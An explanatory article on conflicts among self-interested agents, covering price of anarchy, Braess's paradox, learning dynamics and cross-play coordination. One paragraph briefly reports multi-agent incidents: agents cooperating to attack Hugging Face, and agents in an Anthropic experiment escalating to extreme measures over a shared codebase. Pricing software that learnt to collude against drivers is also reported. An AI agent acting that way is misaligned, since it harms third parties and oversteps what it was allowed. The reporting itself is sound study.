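# Goal conflicts among autonomous agents with local objectives: wasted resources, deadlock and the gap to the global objective

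## Agents, local goals and the global objective

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, or agents, that act in the same surroundings and affect one another's results. Agents may be people, robots, trading programs or language models. Each usually has its own goal, set by whoever built or hired it, while another party, such as a road authority or a network operator, judges the system as a whole. Every agent may do as well as it can by its own measure while the system wastes much of its capacity or stops altogether. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces the idea that selfish behaviour makes a society less efficient back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920.

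### Terms and a worked example

In AI, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a delivery robot and a language model assigned to fix a bug on its own. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) represents a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents as the nodes and their interactions as the edges. Agents can interact without being wired together, so two cars approaching the same junction form such a system for as long as either must allow for the other.

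The local objective of agent i, written u_i, is the measure that the agent tries to improve. It is a function that assigns a number to every combination of actions by all the agents, so an agent's score depends on what the others do even though the agent controls only its own action. The global objective, written G, assigns a number to the same combinations for the system as a whole. An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that the agent's own objective leaves out.

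Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook, illustrate the gap with two people who share a network. Internet traffic follows a set of rules known as TCP, under which a computer slows down when the line becomes congested. A correct version of the software obeys that rule; a defective version keeps sending at full speed. If both users run the correct version, each has an average delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective one, each waits 3. If they differ, the user of the defective version has no delay at all and the other waits 4. With delays written as negative payoffs, and G as the sum of the two, the possibilities are these:

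| | User 2 runs correct version | User 2 runs defective version |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 runs correct version** | −1, −1 (G = −2) | −4, 0 (G = −4) |
| **User 1 runs defective version** | 0, −4 (G = −4) | −3, −3 (G = −6) |

If user 2 runs the correct version, switching to the defective one cuts user 1's delay from 1 ms to 0. If user 2 runs the defective version, the same switch cuts user 1's delay from 4 ms to 3 ms. In both cases, the switch saves user 1 one millisecond and adds three to user 2's delay. Those three milliseconds are the externality, which u_1 does not include. User 2 has the same incentive, so both switch, and the total delay rises from 2 ms to 6 ms.

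The bottom right-hand cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also the only cell that both users would gain by leaving together. This outcome is not Pareto optimal, or lies off the Pareto frontier, because some other outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. The ratio of the two totals, 6 to 2, is this game's price of anarchy, the standard measure of the gap to the global objective.

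This outcome does not require greed. The numbers would be the same if the two users were charities sending medical records, each trying to cut its own delay. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the general form of this game, members of a group who each pursue goals of any kind rationally and separately may all achieve less than if they had not.

### Four ways for goals to meet

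The two network users compete for a scarce resource, and both would benefit if each showed restraint. Other pairs of goals are related in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of problem may not help with another.

Sometimes agents have exactly the same goal and still fail. For example, two drivers approaching each other in a country with no traffic rules both want to pass safely, and they will if both keep left or both keep right. Neither would gain from tricking the other, but they may collide because they haven't agreed on which side to use. Agents share a goal only if they rank all outcomes identically. Two runners who both want to win a race are rivals because each prefers a different winner.

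*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment in which two language models had to make way for an ambulance in simulated scenes. One had been trained on American rules (pull right) and the other on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are old, but they failed because each had learnt a good rule that conflicted with the other's, not because they were weak.

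In a second case, the goals compete for a limited resource. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but if every assistant in town does it, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty, and users have a harder time getting dinner than before. The same calculation applies as in the network table, with more players.

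Some goals are incompatible. If an office has a heater set to 24 degrees and an air conditioner from another supplier set to 19, no temperature satisfies both, and no amount of communication will produce one. How agents settle such a conflict still affects their total payoff. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 10 that only one can have. The incompatibility alone does not reduce their total payoff, which is 10 whoever gets the prize. But if each spends 3 competing for it, the total falls to 4, or an average of 2 each if their chances are equal. A coin toss would avoid that spending and give each an expected payoff of 5.

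Finally, agents may cooperate in ways that harm other people. In 2017 many German petrol stations began to let adaptive software set their prices. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, the stations' margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. The pattern strongly suggests that the programs had learnt not to undercut one another, and drivers paid more as a result.

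Hammond and colleagues divide such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective, as with the two drivers. Conflict is any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, since it covers an overfished lake as well as a war, and it includes the restaurant bookings and the costly fight over the prize. Collusion is cooperation that someone outside the group has good reason not to want, as with the petrol stations.

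The scheme leaves out pure contests, in which whatever one agent gains another must lose. Hammond and colleagues exclude them because cooperation there cannot, by definition, help everyone. The omission matters because principals do give agents goals that cannot all succeed, but it matters less because such goals rarely make a pure contest. The heater and the air conditioner, for example, both run up the electricity bill, so any settlement that lowers the bill creates savings to share. Hammond and colleagues also think that pure contests are rare in real settings.

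Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They think conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' objectives themselves differ from the outcome that people want. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats miscoordination as a true failure that technical measures such as common standards can fix, and conflict and collusion as the natural result of agents maximising their own utility. The network table gives a small example of this, since a cleverer user would find the defective software sooner.

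### The global objective is a choice

Somebody has to define the global objective, G, before anyone can measure how well a system meets it. The petrol stations' pricing programs did well if G is the sum of the stations' profits, but not if G also counts the drivers' fuel bills.

Even when agents agree on whose interests count, there are several ways to combine those interests. The most common G is the sum of the u_i. Another is the smallest u_i, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off agent. A third is the product of the u_i, known as Nash welfare, which favours evenness but depends on every agent's welfare. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) shows that the sum rates a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 the same as a world where everyone has 0.5. The minimum and the product both rate the second world far higher. The same paper notes that these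 two measures also have a weakness, since a single person at 0 reduces either one to 0 however well everybody else is doing.

The choice can change the size of the gap enormously. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, give a road network that shows it. Take their construction with 91 drivers and ten stretches of road in a row. One driver must travel all ten stretches; the other 90 are locals, nine to each stretch, who travel only that one. Each stretch offers a short road, on which the trip takes as many minutes as there are cars, and nine long roads, each of which takes a lone driver 10 minutes. If everyone uses the short roads, ten cars share each one and every local takes 10 minutes. A long road would take 10 minutes as well, so nobody gains by moving, and the pattern is a Nash equilibrium. Three ways to spread the traffic compare as follows:

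| Traffic pattern | Total minutes, all drivers | Longest single journey |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the short roads (equilibrium) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Through driver and four locals on each short road | 750 | 50 |
| Through driver alone on each short road | 910 | 10 |

If we measure total time, the best pattern puts five cars on each short road, and the equilibrium is a third worse. If we measure the longest journey, the best pattern gives the through driver an empty road, and the equilibrium is ten times worse. The choice of measure therefore affects both how bad the equilibrium looks and which pattern should replace it. This is also true of other road networks. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that when delays grow linearly with traffic, the total time at an equilibrium is never more than 5/2 times the minimum, but the longest journey can exceed its minimum by a factor that grows with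 the square root of the number of drivers. The field's founding work also used different measures, the longest delay in the first model and the average delay in a well-known later one.

Minutes can be added across agents, but many objectives have no common unit, so their sum depends on how each agent's payoffs are scaled. Multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by a positive number changes none of its choices, because every option keeps its rank. But it can change the total, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown warn. If user 1's payoffs in the network table are multiplied by ten, both users still choose the defective software, but the highest total is now −4, in the cell where user 1 sends at full speed and user 2 backs off, instead of the cell where both back off. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a game in which tripling one player's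 payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves the sum-based gap from 3/2 to 13/8. The gap in Nash welfare stays at 9/4, because the factor of three multiplies Nash welfare at both the best outcome and the equilibrium, and so cancels.

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right formula for combining agents' costs depends on how comparable those costs are and on which general principles the designer wants the formula to obey. A sum is defensible when every cost is in money or minutes, but much harder to defend when farmers, a city and a power station share a river. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) presents a result in which three basic axioms guarantee that some function of the individual costs ranks all outcomes, but do not determine the form of that function. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent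 Coordination* (2026) repeats an older lesson from welfare economics, that choosing any particular form requires a value judgement. A claim that a group of agents lost 30% of what was possible therefore means little unless the reader knows whose measure it uses.

### Why the question has become practical

A company that runs every robot in a warehouse can choose G and then write each robot's u_i to suit. That arrangement is becoming less typical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, point to cars from several manufacturers on the same roads, power grids where utilities' software interacts with that of households that both use and produce electricity, and robots from different makers in one hospital or factory. Separate parties design these agents for separate purposes. Li and colleagues criticize most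 existing methods for assuming that goals and coordination rules are fixed in advance. When the agents come from separate parties, there may be nobody to set those goals and rules, and there is no obvious party to choose G.

Making agents more obedient to their owners does not close the gap to the global objective. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) observe in *Guardrails Between Agents* that agents perfectly aligned with their owners would still conflict with one another, because the owners' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues go further, arguing that capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous results together even when their objectives are very similar. The network example is a mild case of this, since each piece of defective software serves its user faithfully.

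In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as still relatively rare. Eighteen months later, Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, listed three prominent incidents from a single year that involved several agents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In all three, agents cooperated effectively in ways that harmed other people, and none was a conflict over a resource or a task. Evidence of such conflicts among advanced AI agents comes more from experiments. In one, Anthropic told agents in a shared codebase to convert it to different programming languages, and they often escalated to extreme measures.

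Anderson argues more broadly that a group of agents may lack its members' good properties and may have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. This applies to both kinds of trouble. Developers still test their models almost entirely one at a time. In the safety documents they publish with new models, Anderson found only one multi-agent test, a simulated business competition named Vending Bench Arena, apart from some basic checks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

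## Why individually best choices can make everyone worse off

Testing agents one at a time cannot reveal a loss that appears only when many of them share a resource. Most of the mathematics of such losses concerns traffic, either cars on roads or data packets on a network. In the standard model, called selfish routing, roads slow down as they fill, and each driver takes the quickest route given the routes everyone else takes. Each driver's local objective is a short trip, while the global objective is to keep the total travel time of all drivers low. The model is the same whether a person or a navigation program picks the route.

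### Pigou's two roads

In Pigou's example, two roads connect the same two places. The wide road takes 1 hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes no time when empty and 1 hour when everyone uses it.

The narrow road is faster as long as anyone is still on the wide one, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on the narrow road. At this equilibrium, every trip takes an hour.

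A planner who assigned the routes could do better. With a fraction x on the narrow road, the average trip in hours is

(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then spend an hour and half spend 30 minutes, an average of 3/4. The equilibrium costs 4/3 times as much, and nobody gains from it. Half the drivers lose 30 minutes and the rest come out even.

Drivers free to choose their own road would not keep to the planner's pattern. As *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) points out, those on the wide road would see others finish in half the time. Switching would save them time, but they ignore the delay it causes others. When a fraction x of drivers is already on the narrow road, one more driver spends x hours there and delays the others by a combined x hours, so the trip adds 2x hours to total travel time. A planner stops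 filling the narrow road when 2x reaches 1, the number of hours the wide road takes, but drivers keep switching until x reaches 1. In theory, a toll equivalent to the x hours of delay they cause others would make them stop where the planner would.

### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's example, drivers make poor use of an existing road. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which opening a new road makes every trip take longer.

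Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, 2,000 on each route, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver who has reached A can still take the wide road for 45 minutes, or can cross to B and take the second narrow road for 20. Crossing cuts the trip from 65 minutes to 40, so others follow. A narrow road takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, compared with 45 for a wide road, so every driver prefers the narrow roads whatever the others do. They all drive Start–A–B–End, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returns to one of the old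 routes needs 85.

A planner would send 500 drivers across the link, bringing the average trip down to 64.7 minutes, slightly shorter than without the link. The harm comes from the other 3,500 drivers who cross at equilibrium, when the average trip is about 1.24 times as long as under the planner's pattern. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a version of the network in which adding the link lengthens the trip from 3/2 to 2, a ratio of exactly 4/3.

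Cohen and Horowitz built a mechanical counterpart of the paradox from strings and springs. A weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with two slack strings as alternative support. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise. Stretched length corresponds to delay and force to traffic, so the paradox comes from how the parts share a load.

### How large the gap can get

Let a stand for a full set of choices, one per agent, and C(a) for the total cost. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, define the price of anarchy of a game as

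PoA = (largest C(a) over all Nash equilibria a) / (smallest C(a) over all a)

The ratio is 1 if every equilibrium is as good as the best plan, and greater than 1 otherwise. For a class of games, such as all road networks with a certain kind of delay, the price of anarchy is the highest ratio (strictly, the least upper bound) over the games in the class. A designer can use it as an upper limit on the ratio for any network in the class without knowing the network's exact layout.

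Roughgarden and Tardos assumed so many drivers that no single one affects travel times. They proved that if every road's delay is linear, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, the same as in Pigou's two-road example, whatever the network's size or layout.

A short proof shows where the number comes from. Write f for the traffic on a road at equilibrium, y for the traffic on it in the best plan, and c(x) = ax + b for its delay. At equilibrium every driver is already on a quickest route. So if travel times stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, no rearrangement of the drivers could lower the total, and in particular the best plan could not. Summing over all roads,

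Σ c(f) · f ≤ Σ c(f) · y

The left side is the cost of the equilibrium. The right side is the cost of the best plan, but with the equilibrium's travel times in place of its own. On each road this overstates the plan's cost by at most

[c(f) − c(y)] · y = a(f − y)y ≤ af²/4 ≤ ¼ · c(f) · f

because (f − y)y is largest when y is half of f. The equilibrium therefore costs no more than the best plan plus a quarter of the equilibrium's own cost, which rearranges to 4/3. On Pigou's narrow road the best plan has exactly half the equilibrium traffic, so that example uses up the whole allowance.

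When each agent is big enough to matter, the limit for linear delays rises to 5/2, the bound of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias. A small example reaches it. Three programs share six servers, and a server takes as many seconds as there are programs using it. Each program can complete its job in either of two ways, and must use every server listed:

| | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Program 1** | P1, Q1 | P2, P3, Q2 |
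| **Program 2** | P2, Q2 | P1, P3, Q3 |
| **Program 3** | P3, Q3 | P1, P2, Q1 |

If all three programs use their short plans, no two share a server and each job takes 2 seconds, for a total of 6. If all three use their long plans, each P server has two users and each Q server has one, so each job takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds and the total is 15. Program 1 cannot gain by switching alone, because it would be the third user of P1 and the second of Q1, and its job would still take 5 seconds. The long plans are therefore an equilibrium, with a total time 5/2 times that of the best outcome. The short plans are also an equilibrium, so the definition has to specify the worst one.

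Chandan and colleagues set out the general method behind such bounds, known as smoothness. The analyst looks for two numbers, λ and μ, that satisfy a condition for any two patterns a and a′. Each agent in turn switches from its choice in a to its choice in a′ while the others stay put, and the costs the switchers would bear must add up to no more than λC(a′) + μC(a). If a is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so this sum is at least C(a), and the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). The values 5/3 and 1/3 give 5/2. The proof for small drivers takes the same form, with 1 and 1/4.

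All this depends on linear delays, and real queues often build up far more sharply. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes x^d hours instead of x. At equilibrium everyone still uses it and still needs an hour, but the best plan keeps improving:

| Power d | Share on narrow road in best plan | Average trip in best plan (hours) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.62 | 1.63 |
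| 4 | 67% | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.05 | 18.3 |

With d = 100, keeping about one driver in twenty off the narrow road lets the rest through in under a minute. Roughgarden uses this example in *Resource Augmentation* to show that the ratio exceeds any fixed number if d is large enough. Traffic engineers usually model a road's delay with the fourth power of its traffic, and *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) gives 2.151 as the worst-case ratio for any network of such roads.

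### Why selfish choices settle, and where

These bounds would matter little if drivers never reached an equilibrium. There is a good argument that they will in a congestion game, where the cost of a resource depends only on how many agents use it. If the n users of a road arrive one by one, the delays they meet on arrival add up to c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n), where c(k) is the delay with k users on the road. The total of these sums over all roads is called the potential, Φ.

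When one driver leaves a road with n cars for a road with m, Φ loses c(n), the delay the driver escapes, and gains c(m + 1), the delay the driver takes on. Every switch that saves the driver time therefore lowers Φ by the amount saved. Since the number of possible patterns is finite, these switches must run out, and then nobody can gain by moving. A game with such a function is called a potential game. The two network users with defective software are also playing one, because switching to the defective version saves a user exactly 1 millisecond whatever the other does.

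But Φ counts only the delay each driver meets on arrival and leaves out the delay that later arrivals cause, so it differs from the total travel time. When the link opens in the Braess network and drivers move over to it, Φ falls from about 220,000 to about 160,000, while the total travel time rises from 260,000 driver-minutes to 320,000.

With linear delays, Φ is always between half the total delay and the full total, so the pattern with the lowest Φ has at most twice the minimum total delay. However, agents may stop switching before they reach that pattern. In the server example, Φ is 12 when everyone uses the long plan and 6 when everyone uses the short one, but no single agent can lower Φ from 12 by switching.

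Agents may also take a very long time to settle. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) note in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* that a congestion game always has an equilibrium in which each agent makes one definite choice, but that finding one is "PLS-complete", which in practice means that no known method is fast in every case. The argument from Φ also requires agents to move one at a time. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues show in *The route to chaos in routing games* that when agents all adjust together, a common learning rule can become chaotic as demand grows.

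### Measurements on real networks

Researchers' estimates of the ratio for several cities range from almost nothing to more than 2, partly because of differences in traffic and partly because of the methods used.

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the principal roads of Boston and Cambridge as 246 one-way links and compared selfish routing with the best possible routing for trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio of selfish to best total travel time peaked at 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. In similar models it reached 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. They then closed streets one at a time. Most closures increased travel time under selfish routing, but six in Boston, seven in London and twelve in New York reduced it, so Braess's paradox can arise on ordinary street maps. However, their set-up probably favours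 large gaps between selfish and best routing, because all the traffic in each test ran between one pair of points and delays rose with the tenth power of traffic.

A model with more varied trips gave a much smaller figure. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) used the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case, with 528 pairs of origins and destinations and mostly fourth-power delays. At the median traffic level, about 360,000 trips an hour, the ratio was 1.005, so perfect coordination would have saved half of one per cent.

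Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started instead from speeds recorded minute by minute throughout 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds into traffic volumes, which they assumed were at equilibrium. From the volumes they inferred the trips people wanted to make and the delay curve, and then computed the best plan. For the evening periods of April the ratio averaged about 1.5. On one set of highways it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others. Zhang and colleagues warn that the conversion from speed to volume is only approximate. The method may also overstate the effect of selfish routing, because it doesn't distinguish jams caused by accidents from jams caused by drivers' choices of route.

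Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used data from sensors that thousands of students in Singapore carried on their way to school. They first estimated the price of anarchy at between 1.11 and 1.22. The later version of the study, *Routing Games in the Wild*, replaced that estimate with a safer one. It divides the recorded travel times by the times the same trips would take without congestion, which gives 1.34. No planner could make the trips faster than they would be without congestion, so the price of anarchy must be lower than 1.34. In the first version, the ratio was roughly 1 for students on buses and trains and between 1.40 and 1.94 for those in cars.

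The Singapore data can also be used to check whether people reach an equilibrium. Among students who used the same kind of transport every day, about 94% also took the same route. Their habits had settled, but not on the quickest routes. Leaving aside the fastest student in each group of comparable neighbours, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest in their group, on trips that averaged around 29 minutes. Some may have preferred a cheaper or more sociable route, but the model does not account for those preferences.

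In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2002) simulated data networks in which each router sent packets along the lowest-cost path available. The routing cost per packet was up to 32% higher than when routers pursued redesigned objectives. The redesigned routers were not optimal either, so the gap to optimal routing may have been larger.

Much of the variation in the ratio of total travel time under individual choices to the lowest possible total comes from how busy the network is. In Pigou's example with M units of traffic, the narrow road takes as many hours as there are units of traffic on it, and the wide road always takes one hour. If M is 1/2 or less, the narrow road is best for everyone, and a planner would change nothing. At M = 1 the ratio is 4/3. At M = 10 the drivers put 1 unit on the narrow road and 9 on the wide one, for a total of 10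 hours, while the best plan needs 9.75, so the ratio falls to 1.03. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the ratio tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic whenever delays are polynomials (sums of powers of the traffic). With less regular delay curves it may not, and they give a network of just three roads on which the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

A ratio near 1 therefore means only that rerouting the same cars would not help much. Monnot and colleagues point out that this is also true of a city in complete gridlock, so the ratio does not prove that traffic flows well. The model does not cover how many people drive at all, so it leaves out the damage from overuse of a common resource.

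The theoretical limits have the opposite weakness, since the networks that reach them may be unlike any real one. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* restricts the model to resemble the choices that real commuters face, which excludes Pigou's network because one of its roads takes no time when empty. Even for a real city, an analyst has to decide how bad a delay is for the people who suffer it. In a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) found that the ratio changed with the assumption about how to compare this harm across different groups of users.

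### Spare capacity as a substitute for coordination

If planning everyone's route is impractical, an operator can build more road or cable instead. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a result that supports this. When everyone picks their own fastest route, the total delay is never more than it would be under the best plan for twice as much traffic. This holds however steeply delays rise with traffic, provided that they vary smoothly and extra traffic never speeds a road up.

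Roughgarden gives a simple proof for parallel roads. Suppose r drivers are at equilibrium and each trip takes L minutes, for a total of rL. A planner must now route 2r drivers. The roads that carry fewer drivers than at equilibrium can take at most r drivers in total. The remaining drivers, at least r of them, must use roads that are at least as full as before, where each trip takes at least L minutes. The planner's total is therefore at least rL.

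In a data network where each link has the standard queueing delay, 1/(capacity − traffic), doubling the capacity of every link makes selfish routing perform at least as well as optimal routing did on the original network.

Doubling capacity is expensive, but a smaller margin also helps. A bound in Roughgarden (2016), *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, justifies the common practice of running networks below capacity. If a fraction β of every link stays unused at equilibrium, the price of anarchy for the same queueing delay is at most ½(1 + 1/√β). This limit is 5.5 with 1% spare capacity, about 2.1 with 10%, 1.5 with 25% and 1.2 with 50%. A modest margin therefore rules out the extreme cases, but with 10% spare, selfish routing could still double the total delay.

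The extra capacity has to be on every link, because a single new link in the wrong place can make everyone's trip slower, as in Braess's example. Both results also assume a fixed amount of traffic, but a faster network may attract more.

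## How learning methods and training data create conflicts

The limits on losses from selfish routing apply to drivers who have reached an equilibrium. Learning agents may never reach one, and if they do, the outcome can depend on who trained them and how. Learning can lead to large losses even in games whose price of anarchy is 1.

### Learning while others learn

A learning agent does more of what has worked. If the agents around it are also learning, its experience may come from behaviour they have since dropped. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

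Matching pennies illustrates the effect with two players. Each chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point to player 2 if they differ. Let x be player 1's lean towards heads, from −1 (always tails) through 0 (an even chance) to +1 (always heads), and let y be player 2's. On average, player 1 earns xy per round and player 2 earns −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player is predictable.

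Suppose both players are gradient learners, meaning that each keeps shifting its lean in the direction that raises its own payoff against the other's current play. Player 1's lean then changes at the rate y and player 2's at the rate −x. If both start out favouring heads, player 1 is winning and moves further towards heads, while player 2 moves towards tails. Once player 2 favours tails, player 1 starts moving towards tails too, and when player 1 comes to favour tails, player 2 moves back towards heads. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

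Computer programs learn in steps, and the step size, called the learning rate, affects the path they take. If both players update at once with a learning rate of η, each step multiplies their squared distance from the centre by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out. The spiral continues until the players swing between always playing heads and always playing tails. A lower learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

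Changing the algorithm has a larger effect. If the players take turns, so that player 2 reacts to player 1's latest move, they stay on a fixed loop. If each player instead works out where the next step would take them both and uses the gradient at that point, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. This factor is less than 1 for any η below 1, so the players spiral inwards and settle.

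Circling doesn't reduce the agents' total payoff in matching pennies, because the two payoffs always add up to zero, but in most systems changing course takes effort. *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) uses the term cycling for agents that keep reacting to one another and end up back where they began, wasting computing time. The paper compares this to an arms race, in which two countries keep buying weapons in response to each other and neither becomes safer.

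According to Jensen and Lesser, agents can adapt successfully without the system doing any better, and cycling is one of several ways this can happen. Designers usually assume that if one agent does better and the others do as well as before, the system does better. Jensen and Lesser call this the local improvement assumption. It is true by arithmetic when G is the sum of the u_i, but it often doesn't apply because the other agents do worse.

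In Jensen and Lesser's example, ten agents share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 for useful work, exactly the 8 that each agent needs. If an eleventh agent learns to use the processor, switching takes 22 units, leaving 78. With equal shares, the newcomer goes from nothing to about 7 units, so by its own measure it has learnt something useful, but the other ten each lose almost 1 unit and the total falls. Jensen and Lesser note that a designer could prevent such losses by making the agents independent of one another, but this would also prevent any benefit from working together.

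They also describe lock-in, in which agents gain by conforming to what the others already do. Small early differences can then decide which standard wins, and the winner may be the worse one. Groups that lock in separately may end up with incompatible standards.

### Agents trained apart

Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor face the same problem as the two drivers in a country with no traffic rules. Let x and y now measure how strongly each robot leans left, with negative values meaning right, and let both robots receive a reward of xy. Gradient learners no longer circle in this game. Both quickly learn to always keep left, or both learn to always keep right, depending on whether their combined lean was to the left or right at the start.

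If a manufacturer repeats the training many times from random starting points, about half the pairs of robots will learn to keep left and half to keep right. Every pair will pass its tests perfectly. But if two robots from different training runs meet, they have an even chance of blocking each other.

Each of the two habits is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one solution. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses languages as an example, since one pair of agents might have learnt to communicate in English and another in French. Conventions need not be equally good, so a pair can also become skilled at following a poor one.

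Researchers detect the problem by comparing self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself or the partners it trained with, with cross-play, in which it plays with agents from other training runs. Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players lay out cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and they can give only limited hints about colour or number. Agents that train together invent codes to get more out of each hint. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". A partner from another training run would take it as information about blue cards.

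In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues (2020) paired Hanabi agents from separate training runs and found that they scored lower than with the partners they had trained with. More complicated networks produced more varied strategies across runs and lower scores in these cross-play pairings. The paper's remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours for each partner during training, which is possible because the colours in Hanabi are interchangeable. A code that depends on "blue" then stops working, so agents learn habits that still work after relabelling. This raised cross-play scores considerably, and the best results came from combining it with an extra training task that encouraged agents to act on what they could know about the cards.

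Other-Play did not remove every private code. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compared it with a method that, at its first level, trains agents to take each past action only at face value. The average scores in three-player Hanabi were as follows:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot that imitates human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

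The second method scored about 3.5 points lower in self-play, and its score barely dropped further with unfamiliar partners. But neither kind of agent did well with the bot that imitates people. An agent can avoid inventing its own codes and still not know its partners' conventions.

Relabelling also has a limit in the corridor example. Left and right are mirror images, so relabelling removes any preference between them, and a robot that must choose a side can only guess. If it can also stop and edge past slowly, that may be the better choice with an unfamiliar robot. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes test games of this kind, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

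Even cross-play may understate how poorly products from different companies work together, because the training runs usually differ only in their random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore pairs agents that separate developers might produce by implementing the same algorithm differently, for example with another type of neural network.

Recent language models have much less trouble with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models wrote programs to play Hanabi and other games, and programs by different models worked well together. The study also paired these programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. The program by Anthropic's Fable scored 14.87 with this bot, compared with 5.19 for an agent trained with off-belief learning. After Fable received a written description of the conventions, the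 score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot achieves with copies of itself. Most of the shortfall therefore came from not knowing the conventions. Fable may have outscored the off-belief learning agent even without the description because language models learn from much the same human writing, which gives them common expectations.

Differences in training data can also create conflicts between agents, as with the two models in the ambulance experiment that had learnt American and Indian traffic rules. Li and colleagues imagine a similar problem in a city where several companies' self-driving cars share the streets. All the cars learn to save time and fuel and to avoid collisions, but one brakes hard and late while another leaves more room to stop. When such cars change lanes, each misjudges what the other will do and traffic backs up. At a roundabout, a cautious car takes another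 for an aggressive driver and stops abruptly. A third car, which expected the cautious one to keep a steady speed, sets off a chain of collisions. Over time, all the cars learn to drive slowly, leave large gaps and hesitate at junctions, so there are fewer accidents but journeys take longer and use more fuel.

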